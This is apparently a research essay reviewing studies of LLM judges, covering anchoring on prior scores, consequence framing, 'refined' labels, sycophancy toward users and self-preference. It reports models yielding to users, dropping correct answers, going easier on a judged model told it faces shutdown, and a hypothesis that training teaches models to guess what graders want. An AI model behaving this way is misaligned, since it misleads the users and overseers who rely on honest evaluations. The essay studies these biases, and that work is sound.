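The reply format may explain part of this. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, and a model writes its reply in order, so the written reason could not guide the choice. A judge that reasons at length before deciding might mention labels more often. But a typical user gets the same kind of reply as in these experiments, a verdict with a few lines of justification that may omit the label that decided it.

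### Calling an answer a revision

The labels so far describe when a text appeared or who wrote it. "Framework-enhanced" describes how an answer was produced, and implies that there was an earlier, weaker version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of information in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

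They used 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote them with instructions to be competent but not exceptional. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5 against a list of criteria, under three conditions:

- The judge received no information about the text's history.
- The judge read that the text was a revision.
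- The judge read that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had supposedly received before.

The prior score was a random number below 4, the level at which a text counted as acceptable. The experimenters made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and randomness setting, or 192,000 calls in all. They calculated margins of error from the variation between the 20 texts, not between repeated calls.

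The revision-only condition comes closest to telling a judge that someone has improved an answer, and it seems to have had much less effect than the full history. Scores were generally lower when the judges also saw a prior score. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full history. The experimenters chose this task because its effect was strong, so it isn't typical. The average with no history was also already at the maximum, so this example couldn't have shown a judge rewarding a revision.

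A second test avoids that problem. Infobip, the communications company where the researchers work, had a classifier that judged whether marketing messages complied with the rules, and people had checked its results. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. It corrected 48 of them with no history and about as many, 51, with the revision notice. When it also saw the classifier's wrong label, it corrected only 25.

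The next table compares the full history with no history for the 20 texts. The last column is the change in the share of scores that reached 4, in percentage points.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
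| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest judge, lowered its scores the most. This result is a reason not to assume that newer models, which show less position bias, are also less sensitive to what a prompt says about an answer. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by only 0.05 for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for the other three types of text.

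Scores fell for 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and text that began between 3 and 4.5, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23. This suggests that scores starting near the top of the scale were not the only reason for the decline.

It is less clear why the scores fell. On the creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 93% without any history, but switched almost entirely to 4 with one. It behaved almost identically whether the prior score was 1 or 3.9, although a simple pull towards the prior score would have made its score fall further after a 1. On a summary task, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. The full history also includes the attempt number and a different layout, so the experiment doesn't show that the prior score caused the whole fall.

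Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low prior scores, because they were modelling a system in which accepted texts never return for review. Users who test frameworks are more likely to supply high ones. For example, a user might ask a model to rate the framework answer, get a 9 out of 10, and later ask for a comparison in the same conversation, where the judge can still see the 9. If judges drift towards whatever number they see, the 9 would favour the framework. If they instead treat the history as a sign that an earlier attempt failed, a high score might only remove the penalty.

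The researchers also tested a misleading history on 219 messages from the Infobip data that the original classifier had labelled correctly. When GPT-4.1 was shown a wrong earlier label for each message, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it classified correctly without a history, it switched 17 to the wrong label it had seen.

### Telling the judge what follows from the verdict

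The bakery user mentions a publication date, which gives the judge some information about the consequences of its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of consequence, namely what would happen to the model whose replies the judge was assessing.

The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each marked the same 1,520 replies as safe or unsafe. The replies included harmless answers, subtly harmful ones, overtly harmful ones and refusals. Most answered prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections used to test whether models produce harmful content, and the rest answered general questions from MT-Bench. The experimenters varied only the opening instructions. One version didn't mention consequences. Each of the other three stated one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained,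 low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

In the headline result, DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench replies as unsafe with no consequences stated in its prompt, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide deployment. That is a fall of 9.8 percentage points, but the typical shift is much smaller. In the paper's summary table, the average shift for each judge and message is between −2.2 and −3.5 points across HarmBench and WildGuard. However, the detailed results for those two collections average only −1.6 points (−2.7 on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard). Qwen2.5-72B became very slightly stricter on WildGuard.

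The paper's tables also show shifts larger than 9.8 points. The deployment message lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe verdicts by 12.5 points on flawed MT-Bench answers, and the shutdown message raised it by 11.3 points on MT-Bench refusals. DeepSeek-R1's shifts on MT-Bench range from −30 to +20 points, but each is based on only about ten answers.

The paper's claim that the overall direction is statistically significant is not well supported. Of the 72 results for HarmBench and WildGuard, the paper counts 58 in which the rate of unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same, and compares this with tossing 72 fair coins. That many heads would come up less than once in a thousand attempts. In the detailed tables, the rate fell in 46 cases, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, so the count should be 56, not 58. Six of the ten unchanged results come from Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on refusals, where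 the rate could not fall because the model marked none as unsafe to begin with.

The larger problem is that the 72 results are not independent. They come from eight sets of replies, each assessed by three judges under three messages. If a set contains many borderline replies, all nine of its results may move together. The three messages are also compared with the same no-consequence run, so if a judge happened to be strict in that run, all three will seem to make it more lenient.

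Averaging the nine results for each set leaves eight comparisons. The rate of unsafe verdicts fell in six and rose in two. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, at least six of the eight would fall about 14% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an effect. But the check ignores the size of the shifts and has little power with only eight sets, so it doesn't show that the effect is absent. The paper also reports that the five largest individual shifts are significant. But when researchers pick out the largest of many results and test those, we should expect some to be significant even if the labels have no effect.

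The version without consequences had only a one-line instruction, while the others added a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". No version added an irrelevant paragraph of similar length and urgency, so any extra text might have had a similar effect.

Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, since a mistake would reach more people, and they call it a paradox that judges became more lenient. But in all three messages, a higher score is better for the model under assessment. A judge that was lenient out of something like consideration for that model would be lenient in all three cases. This would be closer to the bakery request, in which a favourable verdict is plainly better for the user.

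DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so its judgements can address the doubt about reasons given only after a verdict. The researchers searched its reasoning in 4,560 judgements for words connected with the consequences and found none. This is surprising because the search terms included "consequence", "permanently" and "production", which one would expect to appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, whether or not the judge was thinking about retraining. The search may have missed some text. The finding agrees with the low rates of mention in the label experiments, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

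### The framework label itself

No published experiment appears to have had a model compare two of its own answers under the labels "framework-enhanced" and "baseline", then compare them again with the labels swapped. In the closest experiment, a model scores single answers with a note attached. This measures refinement-aware bias, which *BiasScope* (2026) defines as a change in a judge's ratings of identical content when a label such as "polished by experts" is present.

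In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks and added the sentence "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined" to each, changing nothing else. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave the original answers an average score of 5.84 out of 10 and the versions with the added sentence 6.61.

The increase ranged from 0.41 points on school mathematics to 1.15 on graduate-level science. This may be because a small model can check a simple sum but has to rely more on the label in advanced physics. If so, labels will affect verdicts most on questions whose answers are hard to verify, which is where users most need a judge.

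Praise alone did not raise the average, which fell to 5.38 with a note that 96% of earlier reviewers had rated the answer highly. Among the favourable cues in the study, only the claim of refinement clearly raised Llama's scores, and that cue is the most similar to "framework-enhanced".

An unfavourable note, which described the answer as raw AI output that no human had reviewed, also changed the score, lowering the average to 5.27. Two identical answers, one with each note, would therefore differ by 1.34 points on average. A request that calls one answer "enhanced" and the other "standard" might likewise raise one score and lower the other, although "standard" is much milder than "raw".

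To check that the notes carried no information about quality, Xu and colleagues showed graduate students 250 pairs of identical answers, one with a refinement note and one without. On a scale where 3 meant equally good, the students' average rating was 2.99. But the students saw both versions side by side and could notice that the text was the same, whereas the judge scored one version at a time. People who read only the annotated version might have been more generous too.

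The study reports results for six other judges only as an average over five kinds of favourable cue. This average was 0.24 points for Llama 3.1 8B, between 0.07 and 0.18 for Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.02 for GPT-4.1. The stronger judges probably reacted less to the refinement note as well, though the average could hide a sizeable reaction if other cues had the opposite effect. Unfavourable cues lowered the scores of all seven judges, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the others. For a current model, a request's description of the baseline may be a greater danger than its praise of the framework.

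Xu and colleagues also examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and a cue changed these numbers in a consistent direction that depended on the kind of cue. When the researchers added the change for an unfavourable cue to the numbers for an answer without a cue, the score fell as if the cue had been in the text. When they subtracted it from the numbers for an answer with the cue, the score recovered. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The researchers tested only unfavourable cues this way, and labels may also affect scores through other mechanisms, but the results show that a fairly simple internal association is enough to change a verdict.

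An older study is closer to the bakery conversation in one respect, because its judges could read the earlier draft. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six judges score refined answers to 500 questions, once alone and once with the history of the refinement. Claude 3.5 raised its average score by 0.17 points when it saw the history, GPT-4 Turbo by 0.14, Qwen2 72B by 0.10 and GLM-4 by 0.09. GPT-4o lowered its average by 0.24 and ChatGPT by 0.29. The averages moved in both directions and none of the shifts was large, although the paper's discussion describes refined answers as consistently scoring higher. A draft also gives the judge something to compare the answer with, so its effect isn't only that of a label.

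Llama 3.1 8B was a judge in two of these studies, with opposite results. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, it was the least affected of eight judges, and a notice of revision with a poor prior score lowered its marks by less than 0.01 out of 5. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a single sentence about professional refinement raised its marks by 0.77 out of 10. The prompts differed in other ways, since one supplied detailed criteria and the other only told the judge to be strict. Even so, a user who finds that one label doesn't affect a model can't conclude that another won't. The wording may also matter, because "revision" means only that someone changed the text, while "professionally refined" and "framework-enhanced" imply that the text got better.

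The studies differ from the framework case in several ways at once:

| Study | What the judge read besides the answers | Main differences from the framework case |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A claim that the answer had been refined | The judge scored one answer at a time, and a pool of six models wrote the answers |
| Ye and colleagues | The history of the refinement | The judge gave scores instead of choosing a winner, and the history added content as well as a label |
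| Kapetanovic and colleagues | A notice of revision, with or without a low prior score | The notice did not claim an improvement, and another model wrote the texts |
| Marioriyad and colleagues, both papers | Dates and descriptions of the author | The judge compared two answers, but the labels said nothing about the method behind them |
| Gupta and colleagues | Consequences for the model under assessment | The judge decided whether a reply was safe, and the message did not single out any reply |

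In the framework case, the judge compares two of its own answers, one label implies a better answer than the other, and the framework's text may still be in the conversation. These features could strengthen one another's effects. But a judge that can read two answers side by side has more evidence than a judge with one answer and a flattering note, and clear differences in quality might outweigh the labels. The judges in the experiments on dates and authors also compared two different texts, and the labels still changed many of their verdicts.

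## Does a judge side with the person asking?

A judge can learn about the answers from their labels, but it can also learn about the user from the request. The bakery user plainly believes in the framework and hopes it will win. Even if the user called the answers A and B, the judge could still favor the framework because the user believes in it.

Researchers can measure sycophancy by asking a judge for a verdict with the user's view hidden and again with it revealed, keeping everything else the same. The sycophancy is the difference between the two results. If a judge prefers the framework answer in 55% of runs without the user's view and in 70% with it, the difference is 15 percentage points. Researchers can calculate this without knowing which answer is better or having a theory of the model's motives.

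Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured a gap of this kind on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Seven models evaluated each post as an unnamed narrator's story and also received it as an ordinary message from the user. Models that had criticised the narrator withheld that criticism from the user in between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. Criticising the user but not the narrator was much rarer, at 4.0% for Llama and zero for Claude.

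Part of this gap may come from the prompts and the scoring rather than from the model trying to please the user. Only the narrator version included a request for an evaluation, and the scoring had just two categories, so a sympathetic reply that passed no judgement counted as approval. The bakery user does ask for a verdict, so the model has less room to avoid giving one.

### When a user's belief is evidence

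A verdict that moves towards the user's view is not always sycophantic. If an experienced baker says that one pricing plan is better, a sensible judge should take that into account. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, dealt with this by adding a third party. They asked six models how likely it was that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that a custom was acceptable in a given country. In one condition, the prompt contained no opinions. In another, it said that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur. In the third, "I" replaced the name.

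The researchers measured each shift in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the model's probability. A shift of 0.4 would move a probability of 50% to about 60%. Positive numbers in the table are shifts towards the stated belief.

| Model | No opinion to user's belief | No opinion to third party's belief | Third party's belief to user's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
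| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The last column isolates the extra effect of the belief being the user's own, which was statistically significant for all six models. However, about four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift also appeared when a stranger held the belief, and a study without that control would have counted all of it as sycophancy. The two small Llama models reacted strongly to the user's belief but hardly at all to the stranger's. The exact sizes are less dependable. When the researchers sampled each answer five times, the extra effect for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.163 to 0.350, though it remained significant.

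The control may also remove too much. As Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, mentioning one person's opinion and no opposing one can hint at what the user thinks. On the other hand, some of the extra shift could be reasonable, because a user may know more than a stranger. The bakery user may have seen the framework help. Even so, a verdict that relies on the user's belief is circular in the same way as one that relies on a label.

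The study also examined whether agreeing with the user made the models' probabilities less consistent. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, it used each model's own estimates to calculate the probability that the model should have given under Bayes' rule:

> P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

A push upwards from the user increased the error when the model's answer was already too high by this standard, and usually reduced it when the answer was too low. Most of this follows from arithmetic, but it means that a correct verdict doesn't prove the judge was impartial. If a judge is too harsh on framework answers, sycophancy could bring its verdict closer to the truth by accident.

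### Arguing with the judge

*Challenging the Evaluator* used five sets of multiple-choice questions to test its prediction that models accept a rival answer more readily in conversation. Each of eight models answered a question, and the researchers found another model that had answered differently. In the conversational version, the user's next message contained the other model's full reasoning. In the judging version, the original model saw both answers in a single request and was asked to choose the more accurate one. The original answer was correct in about half the cases. The table shows how often each model chose the rival answer.

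| Model | Rival answer came as a user's rebuttal | Both answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |

Seven models yielded more often in conversation than when judging side by side, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. GPT-4o mini yielded significantly less often in conversation. Some of the extra yielding corrected mistakes, but GPT-4.1 also abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers in conversation, compared with 13.4% when judging side by side.

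The rebuttal contained no phrase such as "I think", so the gap may come from the format as well as from deference to a user. The effect of wording is clearer when the rebuttal contains no reasoning. When a formal message gave only the rival answer and asked the model to assess it, the models switched 24.1% of the time on average. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", they switched 84.5% of the time and gave up 75.7% of their correct answers. A model could read that sentence as an instruction about what to write, in which case it would be obeying more than being persuaded, but its verdict is equally useless either way.

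A framework author whose judge prefers the baseline can easily end up replying that the framework's answer should be better. If the judge then reverses its verdict, the new verdict is much weaker evidence than the old one. The paper recommends presenting a disagreement as an evaluation task in a new session, which gave the largest net gain in accuracy.

### Questions and statements

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared questions with statements of the same content. The researchers started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" They rewrote each question as ten statements, some affirming the claim and some denying it. The statements were either plain or began with phrases such as "I believe" and "I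 am convinced", with matching versions that began "The user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied ten times to each of the 440 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the replies from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement.

In the paper, replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and the gap between questions and all other versions was 24 percentage points. Among the other versions, plain statements scored lowest, beliefs much higher, and convictions slightly higher still. Using "I" produced more sycophancy than using "the user", but this difference was small compared with the gap between questions and statements. Having a model rewrite a statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

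The low score for questions is partly built into the measure. A neutral question contains no opinion, so a reply can hardly agree with it too much. The study therefore supports leaving one's opinion out of a request. It doesn't show that phrasing an opinion as a question makes it harmless, because all 40 questions were open and none assumed an answer the way "How much better?" does.

### When agreement costs someone else

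In the experiments above, agreeing with the user harmed nobody, but in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) told models about a bet between the user and a friend, so siding with the user meant siding against the friend. The bets used 100 factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The user was right in half the prompts, and the user's claim came first in half. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Mistral Large and a version of Gemini 2.5, which the paper calls Pro in some places and Flash in others. The table shows how often each model declared the user the winner.

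| User's claim | Claude | Mistral | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, placed first | 81.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| Correct, placed last | 83.9% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| Wrong, placed first | 2.0% | 4.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| Wrong, placed last | 4.8% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| Average | 43.1% | 45.3% | 53.0% | 56.1% |

A fair judge would average 50% even if it made mistakes, because its mistakes would fall equally on both sides. Gemini and GPT-4o leaned towards the user, while Claude and Mistral leaned towards the friend. The paper calls the second pattern "moral remorse" and speculates that it comes from training models to be fair.

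All four models chose the user's claim more often when it came last. With Gemini, this nearly doubled the success rate of wrong claims, from 12.5% to 23.9%. The framework answer also comes last in the bakery request.

The smaller leanings are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The researchers sent each prompt 50 times at a setting that makes a model's replies nearly identical. The tests treat these repeats as independent, but the experiment has only 100 questions, so GPT-4o's average of 53% could easily be due to chance.

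Another pair of experiments removed the bet and asked about a single answer, either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" The tendency to side against the user disappeared, and three of the four models said yes significantly more often when the answer was the user's than when it was the friend's. The paper is inconsistent about whether Claude was one of the three. This version is closer to the framework case, where the losing answer is the model's own earlier one, so the judge has no reason to hold back out of fairness to a friend.

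### Effort, feelings and a known user

Signs of effort may sway a judge even when the user states no opinion. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that many chatbots reliably give more positive feedback on things the user is invested in. Li and colleagues found that background information about a user's mood can have a similar effect. When the prompt described the user as lonely, the seven models withheld criticism 12.9 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy. The increase for joy suggests that the models were not only sparing people who seemed fragile.

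Information about the user can also make a model more likely to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models messages containing claims, many of which a good reply should challenge. They measured how often a model failed to challenge such a claim, which they called inappropriate agreement. Placing a paragraph describing the user directly before the message raised the rate by 7 points on average. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of somebody else had little effect. This is a reason to follow eggsyntax's advice and turn off a chatbot's memory before asking for a fresh opinion.

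The users' apparent openness to disagreement made a larger difference. Without any description of the user, the average rate was 34.2% for messages that signalled little openness and 14.0% for those that signalled a lot. The two groups of messages contained different claims, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why training might produce compliance

Chatbots typically go through at least three stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to instructions. In preference training, it learns to produce replies like those that people, or another model, preferred in comparisons.

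Two papers from late 2026 tested the usual explanation for sycophancy, that it comes from preference training, and both found less support for it than one might expect. They tested it in different ways. According to this explanation, if people choose replies that tell them they are right, training will reward agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. There were exceptions, such as a 23.4-point margin for the more agreeable reply when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral claims.

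Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three small models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B) that their developers had released after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, where 50% would be neutral, the models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time straight after pre-training. This supports the idea that compliance can start as a simple association in text, before anyone rewards the model for pleasing people.

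The papers differ on where the remaining pressure comes from. Yang and colleagues point to supervised fine-tuning, which used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a later stage can add sycophancy if a model does the grading. They had Claude Opus write marking criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B to score well with a judge that used either these criteria or criteria for the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original criteria for all 20 values. But the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

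These findings are compatible, because a training stage that can add sycophancy may have added little to three particular models. Neither paper settles the question for flagship models. The largest model in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Larger models that had been through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data that Yang and colleagues studied, so human preferences may have influenced the small models indirectly.

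A more speculative explanation is that demand characteristics also arise in training. Pre-training text includes descriptions of how developers train and grade models, and a capable model may use them to work out what a grader is looking for, much as a student who has read about an experiment can guess its hypothesis. Because grading is never perfect, a reply aimed at the grader will sometimes score higher than an honest attempt at the task. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens high-scoring behaviour, would then strengthen the habit of guessing what the grader is looking for, even if the model never had a goal of obtaining reward.

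Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis on judges of framework answers. Its prediction differs from that of sycophancy when the user hopes the framework will win but the request looks like a test of impartiality. A sycophantic judge should still favour the framework, while a judge that has learned to guess what graders want should become stricter, perhaps too strict, as Orne suspected of people who see through an experiment.

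### Three ways to ask

The user could end the bakery request with "Which is better?", "Is my framework's answer better?" or "How much better is it?" No study covered here compares these three wordings directly, but the experiments suggest how they might differ.

"Which is better?" reveals the least about which answer the asker prefers. It resembles the side-by-side judging in *Challenging the Evaluator* and the neutral questions that Dubois and colleagues used, and the model can name either answer without contradicting anyone. But this wording removes only the cue in the question, and the prompt still mentions the three months of work and the publication date.

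A user who asks "Is my framework's answer better?" tells the judge whose framework it is and offers only one answer for approval. The question is close to "Am I right?", and Ben Natan and Tsur found that most of the models they tested tended to side with the user when asked that. The judge can still say no, but it would be disagreeing with the person who made the framework.

The original request, "How much better is it?", is probably the worst of the three wordings. It presupposes that the framework won, and Dubois and colleagues found that claims produced far more sycophancy than open questions.

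A user can check how much the wording matters by reversing it. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) does this by attaching opposite remarks to the same question, one expressing certainty that a person behaved badly and the other expressing certainty of the reverse. The bakery user could ask "How much better is the second answer?" in one new conversation and "How much worse is the second answer?" in another. If the judge replies "considerably" both times, its reply reflects the wording of the question rather than the answers.

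## Does self-preference matter when both answers come from one model?

Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own output. The model in the bakery conversation wrote both the framework answer it praised and the baseline, so a uniform self-preference should favour neither answer.

Suppose a judge adds a bonus b to the score of anything it wrote. If the baseline deserves a score of q₁ and the framework answer q₂, the judge reports q₁ + b and q₂ + b, and the difference is still q₂ − q₁. The bonus could shrink the difference if it pushed both scores towards the top of the scale, but it would not change the winner. Self-preference can change the winner only if the two answers receive different bonuses, b₁ and b₂, which makes the difference (q₂ − q₁) + (b₂ − b₁). The bonuses could differ if one answer looks more like the model's own work, if one is more familiar to the model, or if only one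 is labelled as written by the model.

### Recognition and familiarity

Two papers from 2024 offered different explanations of self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They gave pairs of news summaries to Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each pair, the model being tested had written one summary, and another model or a person had written the other. They asked the model which summary it preferred and, separately, which one it had written. On both questions, a score of 0.5 means the model leaned neither way.

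On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for self-recognition and 0.91 for self-preference. On a second collection, XSUM, it scored 0.67 and 0.71. Llama 2's scores were all close to 0.5. Better quality explains some of GPT-4's preference but probably not all of it, since human raters chose its summaries over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries. Its recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. However, unrelated training also moved the two scores together. When they trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary, its recognition score on the CNN and Daily Mail articles fell from 0.48 to 0.17, and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.19. These results are compatible with recognition causing preference, but also with a model that tends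 to pick the same summary whichever question it receives. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove their explanation.

Recognition was also much weaker without a second summary for comparison. When GPT-4 read one summary at a time, it gave an average probability of only 4% that it had written its own summaries and 20% that it had written Llama 2's.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for an explanation that doesn't require recognition. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given everything before it. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to the model:

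> perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)]

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are their probabilities. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Text that the model could easily have written has low perplexity.

The researchers first measured self-preference in eight judges, using conversations in which people had chosen between replies from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-percentage-point gap was the largest of the eight, and three judges slightly underrated their own replies. But people preferred GPT-4's reply in almost nine in ten of these pairs. If it was better that often, some of the votes against it were probably mistakes, and an impartial judge would have disagreed with those votes too.

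Most of the six open models the researchers examined next favoured replies with low perplexity, four of them more strongly than people did. At similar levels of perplexity, four of the six chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies. Self-preference could therefore be a side effect of favouring familiar text, since a model's own text is usually familiar to it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity. But the researchers could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, whose self-preference most needed explaining, so the explanation remains untested for that model.

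GPT-4's verdicts suggest that style matters as well. When asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's direct reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) took up this idea and tried to reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks by changing the style of the replies and the data used in later training.

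### When the judge can't tell which answer is right

A model that gets a maths problem wrong may also fail to identify the correct answer when comparing it with its own. It might then pick the wrong answer half the time no matter who wrote it, so picking its own answer isn't enough to show self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these possibilities by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They took questions on which the judge J had given a worse answer than a reference model R, and found a third model K that had also given a worse answer than R. The judge then compared K's answer with R's. If s(x, A, R) is the probability that the judge votes for model A's answer to question x over R's, the extra preference for its own answer is:

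> Δ(x) = s(x, J, R) − s(x, K, R)

Self-preference is the average of Δ(x) over all such questions. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. An analysis without the replacement would have counted the whole 39.1% as bias.

The paper's abstract and introduction describe its two headline figures differently. According to the abstract, 51% of "examples" in earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". This sounds as if most of the bias survived. The introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, which means most of it disappeared.

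The results support the introduction. The main table covers 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and the 89.6% is the average relative reduction across the 50 that don't involve news summaries. Some of these reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Capping them at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. A significant preference remained in 28 of the 54 combinations, which roughly matches the 51%, so that figure refers to combinations, not individual examples. In 21 of the 54, the judge favoured its own wrong answers no more than those of other models.

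An average also hides large differences between judges. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the remaining preference grew steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 models:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Questions it got wrong | Average probability for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
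| 14B | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32B | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The pattern is less regular on coding problems. The largest models made few mistakes, so their results rest on fewer questions, and most of the judges are small or old by current standards. Still, the table gives no reason to expect self-preference to vanish as models improve. The excess may not come from recognition. A model's own wrong answer may persuade it more than another model's because the answer follows the reasoning that misled it.

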